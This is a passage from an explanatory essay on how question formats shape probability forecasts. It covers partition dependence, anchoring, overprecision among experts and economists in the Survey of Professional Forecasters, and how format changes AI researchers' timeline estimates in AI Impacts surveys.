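| IBM rises most among 30 stocks | 50% and 3% | 19.8% and 18.0% | 0.04 |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 50% and 71% | 56.8% and 66.9% | 0.47 |
| An applicant gets a job offer | 50% and 10% | 59.9% and 47.5% | 0.31 |

The difference for IBM was not statistically significant, and the difference for lacrosse was significant on only one of two tests. Most of the effects were smaller than in 2003. These estimates may still understate the effect of real bins, because everyone sees the same division when the bins are on the screen, whereas people could ignore the wording. A third of those who read that Sunday would be "higher than other days" gave an answer near 1/7 anyway, and only 19% answered near 1/2.

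The job question shows that the pull can persist when people have relevant information. Ding and Feldman told participants that a company would make offers to 10 of its 100 applicants, and showed them part of a recommendation letter that called one applicant cheerful, bright and hardworking, but somewhat set in her ways. Both groups gave averages far above 10%, presumably because of the letter, but the wording still changed the average by 12 percentage points.

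The evidence that partition dependence changes decisions is weaker. In 2003, 144 people chose between a certain payment and a larger one that they would receive only if a named company's stock rose most among the 30. When the wording suggested two possibilities, 23% chose the risky option, compared with 11% when it suggested 30. In Ding and Feldman's repeat, the figures were 21% and 24%, a small difference in the opposite direction. However, Ding and Feldman paid everyone a fixed amount, whereas some of the original participants received what they had chosen.

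In two of their five studies, Fox and Clemen found less bias among people who knew more about the topic, which corresponds to a lower w in the model. But in another study, leading experts in decision analysis were still susceptible, although designing questions of this kind is part of their profession. Skill in asking for probabilities apparently doesn't make up for a lack of knowledge about the subject being forecast.

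Suleymanov lists other professionals who have shown partition dependence, including lawyers, doctors, car mechanics and options traders. He finds the traders especially notable because they chose consistently among gambles with known probabilities and showed the bias only when they had to judge the probabilities themselves.

Real money does not reliably remove the effect either. In *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013) looked for it in market prices, where better-informed traders could profit from other people's mistakes. They found clear evidence of it in a two-hour laboratory market and in a several-week experiment with bets on basketball and World Cup football.

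Sonnemann and colleagues also found patterns consistent with partition dependence in horse racing and in markets where traders bet on economic statistics. According to a Caltech news release, the racing data covered 6.3 million starts between 1992 and 2001, and bettors overrated long shots more when fewer horses were running. Partition dependence would produce this pattern, because it pulls the estimate of each horse's chances towards an equal share, which is 20% in a race of five and 10% in a race of ten. The racing data alone are weak evidence, because races with few horses may differ in other ways. Sonnemann and colleagues accept that a different theory might explain any one of their four studies, but argue that no alternative explains them all.

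### Wider ranges without more knowledge

Partition dependence could also partly explain why bins produce wider ranges and higher hit rates. Suppose an overprecise forecaster answers many questions that each have five bins. She puts 70% on the middle bin, 15% on each neighbour and nothing on the outer two, but the truth falls in the middle bin 40% of the time, in each neighbour 20% of the time and in each outer bin 10% of the time.

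If we apply the SPIES rule to her actual beliefs, her 90% range covers the middle bin, one neighbour and a third of the other, and its hit rate is about 67%. A pull of 0.3 lowers the middle bin to 55% and raises the neighbours to 16.5% each and the outer bins to 6% each. Her range then covers the middle three bins and a third of an outer one, and its hit rate rises to about 83%. This happens without her learning anything about the subject or her own limits, and she would have received the same correction if her original beliefs had been accurate.

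A second forecaster puts 90% on the middle bin and 2.5% on each of the other four, and these probabilities match the actual frequencies. Her range should be one bin wide, with a hit rate of 90%. The same pull widens it to 3.7 bins and raises its hit rate to 97%.

The pull raises both forecasters' hit rates, but it improves only the overprecise forecaster's interval score, where lower is better. If we measure width in bins and assume that outcomes are spread evenly within each bin, that forecaster's average score falls from 6.6 to 4.8, while the calibrated forecaster's rises from 3.0 to 4.0.

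This mechanism probably does not explain all of SPIES's advantage. In the 2010 experiment in Washington, doubling the total span covered by the 10-degree bins barely changed the width of the ranges, and people gave many bins no probability at all. If w were constant, the weighted average would put some probability on every bin and give wider ranges over the wider span. People may divide probability too evenly only among the bins they consider plausible.

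The bins also have to be spread around the right dates. If most of them cover early dates, the tendency to spread probability evenly across bins shifts it towards those dates, and the resulting range can be wide and still exclude the actual date.

### Earlier answers as anchors

Many surveys ask for several probabilities about the same quantity, so an answer can also depend on earlier ones. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, studied this in online and workbook surveys of experts, where no interviewer is present to notice inconsistent answers. They added two anchors, which are numbers that draw later estimates towards them, to the weighted average. Both anchors came from the expert's own earlier answers. Prava and colleagues call this carryover, and in their model the previous answers carry over,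 not the bins or a change of format.

For example, an expert might believe an event is 10% likely, when the equal split for a yes-or-no question is 50% and her last two answers were 40% and 30%. With made-up weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 on these four numbers, she would say 6% + 10% + 4% + 3% = 23%. If her last two answers had both been 5%, she would say 17%.

Prava and colleagues fitted their model to two data sets and found that the amount of bias depended on the order of the questions and on whether they appeared on the same page. Anchoring persisted even in carefully designed questionnaires, so they propose estimating the biases and correcting the answers afterwards.

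### Ways to remove the effect of the bins

The simplest precaution is to use several sets of bins, but averaging the results is not enough. In the milestone example, all three sets raise the answer of a forecaster who believes 10%, so her average is 22.5%. Comparing two of the sets shows how strongly the bins affect her answers. Her answers of 14.5% and 31% differ by 16.5 percentage points, and the equal splits, at 25% and 80%, differ by 55. Dividing the first difference by the second gives w = 0.3, which the analyst can use to recover the 10%.

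This works only if the pull is equally strong for both sets of bins and the first answer doesn't influence the second. Suleymanov's results cast doubt on the first condition, and the anchoring that Prava and colleagues found casts doubt on the second. Giving each set to a different randomly chosen group avoids this anchoring, but the analyst then learns only the average pull, not each person's.

A statistical correction also needs a good estimate of w. For example, a forecaster whose w is 0.1 and who believes the probability is 10% will state 14% on a two-bin question. If an analyst assumes w is 0.3, the correction gives (14% − 15%)/0.7, or about −1%, which is impossible.

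Clemen and Ulu base a different correction on a property they call interior additivity, and report preliminary evidence that it reduces partition dependence. The weighted average shows why some corrections don't need an estimate of w. If someone believes that the chance of a milestone is 10% by 2030 and 40% by 2035, a pull of 0.3 leads her to answer 22% and 43% when asked about each date separately. Both answers include the same 15% from the equal split, so subtracting one from the other removes it and leaves 21%, which is 0.7 times the 30% she believes for the years between. The probability of every period between two dates shrinks by this same factor, so the analyst can compare those periods without knowing w. But the probabilities before the first date and after the last still include the extra 15%, and a 90% range depends mostly on those tails.

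In the experiments in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, untrained people's lower and upper probabilities also depended on how the question divided the possibilities. Someone who knows nothing could avoid this dependence by answering "between 0% and 100%" whatever the bins.

Letting the forecaster choose the bins could work better if she makes them equally likely. If she believes that each of four bins has a 25% chance, a pull towards 25% changes nothing. *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities Through Exchangeable Events* (Baillon, 2008) uses a related method, which looks for events that a person would be equally happy to bet on. For a milestone, the forecaster would first find the year that makes "by then" and "later or never" equally attractive bets. She would then keep splitting each part in the same way. After four rounds, the earliest bin would hold 1/16 of the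 probability, or about 6%, so it would end close to the lower end of a 90% range. Each split depends on the one before, so an early mistake affects the later ones.

The edges of these equally likely bins are fractiles, so asking forecasters for fractiles is a more direct way to get much the same information. There are no bins to influence the answer, but a forecaster may anchor on the first year she thinks of and place the others too close to it. The experiments on question order give this worry only limited support, since giving a best estimate first rather than last usually made little difference to people's ranges. However, people may anchor on a number they never write down, which changing the question order would not reveal.

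Fractile questions also remove any benefit from partition dependence. For the overprecise forecaster with five bins, a perfect correction for partition dependence would recover exactly what she believed, and her hit rate would fall from 83% back to 67%.

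## How experts do, including economists who forecast in bins

Most of the experiments so far tested students or people recruited online, often on subjects they knew little about. Experts give better ranges in some ways, but their hit rates are usually well below the confidence they state. Economists who have filled in bins for decades are overprecise too, at least when they forecast more than a year ahead.

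### Professionals and students answering the same questions

To compare experts with novices, McKenzie and colleagues recruited two groups with different knowledge, 43 information technology (IT) professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego. Everyone gave direct 90% intervals for the same 40 quantities, 20 about the university and 20 about the IT industry. The researchers told them to expect about four misses.

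Each group was therefore expert on one subject and novice on the other. This design matters because the professionals were on average 17 years older than the students and more of them were men, and one set of questions might have been easier. If older people gave better ranges, the professionals would have done better on both subjects, whereas expertise would give each group an advantage only on its own subject.

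Half the questions asked for percentages, such as the share of the university's students who came from San Diego (24%). On these questions, the experts' ranges were narrower than the novices' and their midpoints were closer to the truth. The experts' hit rate (44%) was not significantly different from the novices' (41%).

The two changes can cancel out because the hit rate depends on how wide a range is compared with the error of its midpoint. The table shows a made-up example in percentage points, assuming that errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 for the novice and 10 for the expert. Lower interval scores are better.

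| Forecaster | Spread of midpoint errors | Width of the 90% range | Hit rate | Average interval score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overprecise novice | 20 | 22 | 42% | 168 |
| Overprecise expert | 10 | 11 | 42% | 84 |
| Expert who keeps the novice's width | 10 | 22 | 73% | 49 |
| Calibrated novice | 20 | 66 | 90% | 83 |
| Calibrated expert | 10 | 33 | 90% | 41 |

The overprecise expert is twice as accurate as the novice, but her range is half as wide, so their hit rates are the same. Her interval score, where lower is better, is still half the novice's, so her knowledge still helps. However, a novice who gave a range wide enough to reflect her ignorance would score about as well as this expert.

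McKenzie and colleagues think experts narrow their ranges because people want to be informative as well as accurate. Feedback may encourage this, because a client can see immediately that a range is narrow but may have to wait years to find out whether it contained the true value. The client also needs many such ranges to judge the expert's calibration.

Naive sampling would also produce this pattern, because the hit rate of a range based on remembered cases depends on the number of cases, not on how close together they are. An expert may remember cases that resemble the new one more closely, which would make her range narrower and better placed. But her hit rate will stay the same unless she also uses more cases.

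The other half of the questions were about IT and asked for quantities such as IBM's revenue. Experts did slightly better than novices on these, with a hit rate of 43% against 36%. Their midpoints were again closer to the truth, but their ranges were no narrower. The true values averaged more than 27 billion, compared with about 12,000 for the university questions. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the students could not make their ranges wide enough for such large numbers, so they regard the experts' higher hit rate as an exception. They may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and the exception covers half of their questions.

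In a second experiment, McKenzie and colleagues showed the percentage questions to 136 other students and asked them to predict the results. The students correctly expected experts to give narrower ranges with more accurate midpoints. They also expected the experts' ranges to contain the truth 75% of the time, but the real figure was 44%. Their guess for novices, 48%, was much closer to the actual 41%. Someone who consults an expert for a reliable range is therefore likely to be disappointed, though the expert's midpoint may still be useful.

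### Other experts, and the value of feedback

Earlier studies that McKenzie and colleagues review found similar hit rates among professionals. Russo and Schoemaker questioned people in advertising, petroleum and money management about their own fields, and their 90% and 95% ranges typically had hit rates of 40% to 60%. Önkal and colleagues asked experts and well-informed novices to forecast exchange rates. The experts made better point predictions, but the two groups' 90% ranges had similar widths and hit rates, with hit rates between 40% and 56%.

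Yates, McDaniel and Brown asked finance students to assign probabilities to six bins of stock price changes, and the students were still overconfident. Graduate students were more overconfident than undergraduates, although the two groups' predictions were very similar.

Tomassini and colleagues found much better calibration among auditors estimating account balances. The auditors' 98% ranges contained the truth 93% of the time, and their 50% and 80% ranges were too wide. But the researchers had trained the auditors in probability distributions, let them revise their answers, and had no novice group for comparison. The good results could have come from the auditors' expertise, the training or the fractile questions. The four-step method also gave fairly good results with experts, but again there was no randomised comparison.

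Experts were less overprecise than laypeople in a survey about COVID-19. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* reports that experts gave ranges for four outcomes. Each range should have had a 75% chance of containing the outcome, but on average fewer than half did. Laypeople did worse, even those who scored in the top quarter on a test of numeracy. The numbers of deaths and infections were large and had no obvious upper limit, so this may be another case where novices failed to make their ranges wide enough. The survey is weak evidence about experts in general, because all four outcomes depended on the same pandemic, which was more severe than most experts had predicted.

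Deaves, Lei and Schröder, in *Forecaster overconfidence and market survey performance*, studied a panel of German stock market forecasters and found that the weaker ones tended to be more overconfident. They gave more extreme forecasts, and their ranges contained the outcome less often. A professional's skill may therefore be a better guide to her calibration than her professional status, which is a weak one.

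According to *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, a lot of practice with immediate and unambiguous feedback can reduce all three kinds of overconfidence, but people rarely get feedback like this. Some weather forecasters do, because they give the chance of rain tomorrow and find out the next day whether it rained.

Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, found good calibration in another setting with many scored questions. Forecasters' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3 percentage points, and by about 1 point when they were trained and worked in teams. However, they gave probabilities for stated events, which people find easier than producing ranges.

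### What economists do with bins

*Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, describes the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has asked economists to forecast in bins for decades. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs the survey, which covers the US economy every quarter and has data going back to 1968. The economists give a single best forecast for each variable. For some variables, such as growth and inflation, they also divide 100% among bins such as below 0%, 0% to 1% and 1% to 2%, with open-ended bins at both extremes. In May 2024, for example, they gave on average a 40% chance that core inflation (which leaves out food and energy prices) would be between 2.5% and 2.9% that year.

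The survey uses the partitioned format, so it shows what happens when experts use bins repeatedly in their own field. Responses to a similar survey by the European Central Bank (ECB) suggest that professionals take the question seriously. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024) reports that the ECB survey's participants put probability on nearly six bins on average and rely mainly on judgment rather than statistical models.

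Campbell and Moore analysed 16,559 forecasts from the US survey in *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2024). They counted a forecast as correct if the outcome fell in the bin the economist thought most likely, and treated that bin's probability as the economist's confidence. The economists were 53% confident on average but correct only 23% of the time, according to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024). Even when they put 100% on one bin, they were right only about two-thirds of the time.

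Optimism about the economy was not the problem, since Campbell and Moore found little optimistic bias in economists' forecasts (*Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology*, Psychology & Psychiatry Journal, 2024). They split the data into two halves, explored one, and gave priority to results that also appeared in the other. They also found that more experienced forecasters were right more often but were more confident too, which offset the improvement. Similarly, when McKenzie and colleagues asked for intervals directly, experts were more accurate but gave narrower ranges.

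The figures of 53% and 23% describe the economists' favourite bins, and we cannot compare them directly with the hit rate of a 90% range. Suppose two economists both put 53% on growth of 2% to 3%. One divides the remaining 47% equally between the two neighbouring bins. The other spreads it across six bins:

| Growth | −1 to 0% | 0 to 1% | 1 to 2% | 2 to 3% | 3 to 4% | 4 to 5% | 5 to 6% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
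| First economist | 0% | 0% | 23.5% | 53% | 23.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Second economist | 3% | 5% | 15.5% | 53% | 15.5% | 5% | 3% |

Suppose growth actually follows a bell curve centred on 2.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. It will land in the two economists' favourite bin 23% of the time, so both will look like the average economist in Campbell and Moore's data. But if we use the SPIES rule to turn their bins into 90% ranges, the first economist's range is 2.6 points wide and contains the true figure about 55% of the time, while the second's is 4.2 points wide and contains it about 77% of the time.

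In his column *The future looks (too) bright*, Orrell (2013) says that the survey's 90% ranges missed actual GDP growth more than a quarter of the time over more than 40 years. Their hit rate was therefore below 75%, which is better than the roughly 50% typical of direct intervals in the laboratory. However, Orrell does not explain how he turned the bins into ranges, or whether he used each economist's answers or the group's average.

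The distinction between individual and average answers matters because averaging bins widens the forecast whenever economists disagree. Suppose one economist puts 53% on growth of 1% to 2% and 23.5% on each neighbouring bin, and another does the same around 3% to 4%. Each of their 90% ranges is about 2.6 points wide. Averaging their probabilities bin by bin gives a range about 4.1 points wide, whereas averaging the ends of their ranges would leave the width at 2.6 points. The Philadelphia Fed publishes the average probabilities, so someone who reads its chart sees a wider forecast than a typical economist gave. Averaging protects that reader against one economist's mistake, but not against a mistake they all make.

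Economists' measured accuracy also depends on which figures we check their forecasts against. Government statisticians revise their estimates of growth and inflation for years, and a revision from 2.9% to 3.1% can turn a correct forecast into a wrong one. *The Calibration of Probabilistic Economic Forecasts* compared professional forecasts with both the first published figures and later, thoroughly revised ones, and found strong evidence that forecasts of recessions and inflation were badly calibrated.

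The number of forecasts also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Many people forecast the same outcome, as in the 2010 temperature experiments, so one unexpected recession can make them all wrong.

### The effect of looking further ahead

Campbell and Moore's overall figures combine forecasts made long before the outcome with those made shortly before it. Marco Del Negro, an economist at the New York Fed, separated forecasts by how far ahead they were made in an analysis he describes on Liberty Street Economics. He used forecasts of output growth and inflation from 1982 to 2022, made one to eight quarters ahead. The eight-quarter forecasts were made in the first quarter of the year before the one being forecast, and the one-quarter forecasts were made in the fourth quarter of the forecast year.

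For each forecast, he compared the economist's actual error with the uncertainty implied by her bins:

ratio = (forecast error)² / variance of her belief distribution

If economists are calibrated, this ratio should average 1. A higher average means they are overprecise, and a lower one means they allow for more uncertainty than necessary.

The average ratio was between 2 and 4 for forecasts made one to two years ahead, and below 1 for those made less than a year ahead. The economists were therefore overprecise about the next year but somewhat underprecise about the current one.

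If we assume bell curves, a 90% range would contain the truth about 75% of the time with a ratio of 2, and about 59% of the time with a ratio of 4. The two hypothetical economists who put 53% on growth of 2% to 3% have ratios of about 5.2 and 2.2, so the long-range results fall somewhere between their ways of filling in the bins.

A few years with very large errors could also produce a high average of squared errors, even if most forecasts allowed for too much uncertainty. For example, if nine forecasts have a ratio of 0.5 and the tenth has a ratio of 20, the average is 2.45. Del Negro found the same overall pattern when he left out the COVID-19 period, but the size of the long-range overprecision depended on which years he included, especially for inflation.

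The evidence is stronger for growth than for inflation. For growth, the ratio was significantly above 1 only for forecasts more than six quarters ahead. For inflation, the 90% uncertainty bands around the average ratio included 1 at every horizon, so even the long-range forecasts may have been calibrated. About 40 years of data provide few independent tests of a two-year forecast.

Economists were underprecise at short horizons, while Campbell and Moore found much overconfidence overall. The two studies measured different things, and both results can be true of the same forecast. The second economist in the growth example, for instance, gave small probabilities to distant bins. If growth varied with a standard deviation of 1.15 points instead of 1.7, her ratio would be 1 and her 90% range would contain growth about 91% of the time. But growth would fall in the bin she considered most likely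 only about 33% of the time, and she gave that bin 53%.

Hu and Simmons found a similar combination in the laboratory, where bins sometimes widened people's ranges but also made people more confident in their best guess. The overall figures of 53% and 23% don't show whether economists are also overconfident in their favourite bins at short horizons.

Economists become more certain as the outcome approaches. In *An Investigation into the Uncertainty Revision Process of Professional Forecasters*, Clements, Rich and Tracy (2024) found strong evidence that the variance of their forecasts falls as the horizon gets shorter, as it should if they are learning from new data. But it seems not to fall enough. For example, an economist's errors might have a standard deviation of 2 points at two years and 0.4 at one quarter, while her bins imply 1.2 points and 0.6. Her stated uncertainty falls by half,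 when it should fall by four-fifths to keep pace with her errors. The ratio of her error variance to the variance her bins imply is about 2.8 for the long forecast and 0.44 for the short one.

The bins may be partly responsible for the excess uncertainty at short horizons. By the fourth quarter, an economist has seen most of the year's data and may be able to forecast growth to within a few tenths of a point, but she cannot express that precision if the bins are one point wide. Even if she puts 100% on one bin, spreading the probability evenly within it gives a standard deviation of 0.29 points. If she expects growth of about 2% and has to split her probability equally between the bins on either side, the standard deviation is 0.58 points. Del Negro used a more flexible statistical method that does not depend on spreading probability evenly, but any method requires an assumption about what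 an economist believes within a bin.

Partition dependence, the pull towards equal probabilities across bins, could add to this effect. It changes a nearly certain forecast more than a widely spread one, so it would matter most when the outcome is close. Both explanations suggest that bins can make experts look less precise than they are.

The overprecision at longer horizons probably has more to do with how economists think about the future. Del Negro cites Patton and Timmermann, who found that forecasters disagree more at longer horizons and argued that differences between their models of the economy matter more there. An economist who uses the wrong model will make larger errors than the model implies, and she may not allow for this. Soll and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in the laboratory, where people allowed for variation in the world but not for their own ignorance about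 it.

Economists may also trust their private information too much. In *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, Adam, Kuang and Xie separated the survey's forecast revisions into a part that followed from public data and a part that reflected private information. The forecasters overreacted to their private information for almost all variables and horizons. Someone who overestimates how reliable her private information is will also give a range that is too narrow.

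Economists who used the same bins for years still differed in how uncertain they were. In Del Negro's analysis, the standard deviations of forecasts for next year's growth were usually below 1 percentage point for the least uncertain economists and often above 2 for the most uncertain. If the forecasts are bell curves, their 90% ranges are less than 3.3 points wide and more than 6.6 points wide, respectively. The differences between economists were larger than the changes in their average uncertainty over 40 years, and economists who were unusually certain in one survey tended to remain so.

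Economists' uncertainty did not always rise when it should have. Their average uncertainty about the following year's growth doubled in 2020. But their average uncertainty about inflation did not rise dramatically from 2020 to 2022, even though most of them sharply raised their inflation forecasts.

Average uncertainty about growth had also fallen between the 1980s and the early 1990s, which Del Negro thinks reflects economists gradually learning that the economy had become more stable. Such long-term trends are hard to separate from the effects of changes to the survey's bins over the years. In the 2010 experiment in Washington, finer bins gave narrower ranges even though people were forecasting the same temperature. Finer bins could likewise make economists appear more certain when their views had not changed.

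Decades of scored forecasts at least make it possible to correct economists' answers afterwards. In *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, Han and Budescu (2022) developed a method for adjusting a whole belief distribution with a single number, and illustrated it with data from the US survey. Del Negro's results suggest that the right adjustment depends on the horizon. Widening every forecast equally would improve the two-year forecasts but worsen the one-quarter ones.

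### Financial officers who gave percentiles

In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) surveyed chief financial officers using fractile questions, which asked for the 10th and 90th percentiles of the return they expected from the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. The true return should have fallen between these figures 80% of the time, but did so only 36% of the time.

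If we assume a bell curve, an 80% range that contains the truth 36% of the time is a little over a third as wide as it should be. The economists' ratios of 2 to 4 imply ranges between 50% and 71% of the right width, and those ratios come from their long-range forecasts, which are their worse ones. The two surveys differ in too many other ways for us to attribute this difference to the bins.

The economists forecast growth and inflation as part of their jobs, but a financial officer can run a company's finances well without predicting the stock market. Share prices also vary much more than economic growth. If annual returns had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, a calibrated 80% range would be about 46 points wide, for example from a loss of 16% to a gain of 30%. A financial officer may feel that giving such a wide range makes her look ignorant. Orrell similarly argues that economists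 sound more expert when they forecast 1% growth than when they forecast growth between −2% and 4%.

The two groups also faced different surprises. A stock market crash can make nearly all the financial officers miss in the same quarter, and a recession can do the same to the economists.

Even if the two groups had forecast the same thing, the economists would have gotten a hint from their bins about which values were plausible, while the financial officers had to think of the extreme values themselves.

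Bins do not eliminate overprecision in experts, since economists who have used them for years still put far too much probability on their favourite bin. But every economist in the survey answers in bins, so there is no control group to show how overprecise they would have been with another format. A ratio of 3 could be an improvement on a ratio of 6 with direct intervals, or no improvement at all. To find out, the Philadelphia Fed could randomly assign some of its economists to give the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the same variables and compare the two groups' interval scores over several years.

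## AI researchers asked the same question in two formats

AI researchers, unlike the Philadelphia Fed's economists, have taken part in a randomised comparison of formats. AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group, has surveyed them four times about when AI will reach capability milestones, randomly assigning each person one of two formats. Half get cumulative questions, where they are given a year and estimate the probability, and half get fractile questions, where they are given a probability and estimate the year. In 2023, the cumulative group's answers implied a 50% chance of human-level AI within 34 years, and the fractile group's implied a 50% chance within 17 years. Neither group used bins, so the surveys are only indirect evidence about SPIES.

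### Who answered, and what AI Impacts asked

In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran the first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. The main question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", which is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The fractile group gave the years by which this had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, while the cumulative group gave the probability that it would happen within 10, 25 and 50 years.

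AI Impacts kept the questions almost the same in later surveys, but the fixed years are now usually 10, 20 and 50. The 2022 survey again covered the two conferences. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), added four more conferences and journals. The latest survey is from December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026. According to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

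| Survey | Researchers | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

These dates combine the two formats. Each researcher answered only some of the questions, so each date is based on fewer people than took the survey. In 2023, for example, 1,714 people answered the question about high-level machine intelligence and 774 answered the one about full automation.

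AI Impacts also asks about narrower milestones. In 2016, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant within about 6 years, and of writing a *New York Times* bestseller within 33 years. They expected it to take 43 years for AI to prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish, but by 2023 the estimate had fallen to 22 years. In 2023, researchers also expected it to take 17 years to build a machine that could wire a new house, and 19 years to build one that could research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper. These estimates also combine answers from both formats. In 2016, Grace and colleagues found that the format affected the answers to every question about dates, so the effect extends beyond the distant and rather abstract idea of machines that can do everything.

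Zhang and colleagues ran a follow-up survey in 2019. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns against direct comparisons with it, because Zhang and colleagues reworded many questions and changed the definition of high-level machine intelligence. Surveys that ask for probabilities at different fixed years could also be hard to compare. Suppose a researcher treats three dates as dividing the future into four bins and is drawn towards giving each bin the same probability. Equal probabilities would imply a 25% chance within 10 years if the dates are 10, 20 and 50 years away, but a 75% chance if they are 1, 5 and 10 years away. If the researcher believes the chance is 10% but moves 30% of the way towards equal probabilities, they would say 14.5% with the first set of dates and 29.5% with the second.

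### How large the gap is

In 2016, Grace and colleagues estimated the effect of the format with a regression on each person's 50% date, controlling for gender, seniority, citations and region. The coefficient for the fractile format was −0.34 on a logarithmic scale. Since e^−0.34 is about 0.71, people who answered fractile questions expected high-level machine intelligence in about 29% fewer years than those given the other format. The estimate was only just significant (p = 0.044), with a 95% confidence interval of 1% to 49% fewer years.

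In the much larger 2023 sample, the fractile group's 50% date was 17 years away, half the cumulative group's 34. This does not show that the effect had grown since 2016, because the 2016 regression compares individuals' dates, whereas the 2023 figures come from each group's average curve, which a few very late forecasts can affect differently. The fractile format produced earlier dates in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

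The 17-year gap between the two formats is larger than the change that attracted most attention in 2023, when the combined date moved 13 years earlier in a single year. If AI Impacts had used only cumulative questions in 2022 and only fractile questions in 2023, the switch alone could have produced a shift of that size. We can rule this out because AI Impacts used both formats each time. Even the later of the two dates in 2023, 34 years away, was closer than the combined date in 2022, which was 37 years away.

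Because respondents were randomly assigned to a format, the comparison between formats is more reliable than the dates themselves. Only about 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and about 10% did in 2024. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its sample. Low response and underrepresentation could both make the average date unrepresentative, but they affect the two formats equally. Dropouts could have biased the comparison if one format had driven more people away, but few people dropped out. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods reports that 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the final page, and that on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

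Each person also kept the same format throughout the survey, to reduce confusion. This prevented answers in one format from influencing answers in the other, a problem with the Pittsburgh temperature forecasts in 2010. But no researcher answered both ways, so we cannot tell whether everyone shifts by a moderate amount or a few people shift enormously.

### Tasks and occupations

The description of the milestone moved the dates even more than the format did. Some researchers forecast "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. If machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Yet the 50% date for occupations was 69 years later than the date for tasks in 2023, and 56 years later in 2024.

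Grace and colleagues do not know why. Before researchers gave a date for full automation, they had to forecast when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation that would be among the last. Thinking about a difficult case may have led them to give later dates. The task question also included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and the occupation question did not. Some people may have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or may have given the date when employers would adopt the machines, despite an instruction to consider only feasibility.

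A forecaster could give a well-calibrated range for a milestone as she understands it and still miss if the researchers scoring her forecast define it differently. A precise definition, such as a score on a named test, makes this mismatch less likely.

### Turning three answers into a curve

Three answers give only three points on a person's belief distribution. To fill in the rest, AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero today and rise towards 100%. If t is the number of years from now, the probability that the milestone has arrived is

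F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) × ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, from x = 0 to x = t/θ

Here k controls the shape of the curve, θ stretches it over a longer or shorter time, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total 100%. A curve with only two adjustable numbers usually cannot pass through three points exactly, so in 2016 Grace and colleagues chose the k and θ that minimised the sum of squared differences between the curve and the person's three probabilities.

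Suppose a researcher gets the cumulative questions and says there is a 10% chance within 10 years, 25% within 20 years and 70% within 50 years. The best-fitting curve has a k of about 2 and a θ of about 20.5 years. When k is 2, the formula simplifies to

F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ) × e^(−t/θ)

which gives 9%, 26% and 70% for the three dates. The curve reaches 50% after about 34 years, so this made-up researcher resembles the cumulative group of 2023.

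A second researcher gets the fractile questions and answers 5, 17 and 40 years for probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. Her curve also has a k of about 2, but her θ is about 10.1 years.

We can now express both researchers' beliefs as bins. The first gave 10% within 10 years and 25% within 20, so we only need to subtract to get 15% for the bin covering years 11 to 20. For the second, we have to read the values for 10, 20 and 50 years from her fitted curve.

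| Format of the original answers | Within 10 years | 11–20 years | 21–50 years | Later or never |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cumulative | 10% | 15% | 45% | 30% |
| Fractile | 26% | 33% | 37% | 4% |

The first researcher's bins do not give a 90% range with a definite upper end. The SPIES rule would start with the 45% bin, then add "later or never" at 30% and years 11 to 20 at 15%, for a total of exactly 90%. Her range would start at 10 years and have no upper limit, because the "later or never" bin is open-ended. A range that leaves 5% on each side has the same problem, because 30% of her probability lies beyond 50 years and the 95% point falls within that bin.

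The gamma curve fills in the missing upper end, giving her a 90% range of about 7 to 97 years. She said nothing about the period after 50 years, so the 97 comes from the shape of the curve. Every gamma curve also eventually approaches 100%, so it can't represent a chance that the milestone never arrives. If she meant half of her last 30% as that chance, the curve misrepresents her forecast.

The second researcher's 90% range is about 4 to 48 years. She stated the 10% and 90% points herself, so the curve extends her answers only a little at each end. The estimated ends of a range depend less on the choice of curve with fractile answers at 10%, 50% and 90% than with cumulative answers whose last fixed year comes too early.

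The first range is 90 years wide and the second is 44. But the upper end of each is about 13 times as far away as the lower end, so the two researchers are equally uncertain in proportion to the waiting time. The main difference is that the first researcher expects the wait to be about twice as long.

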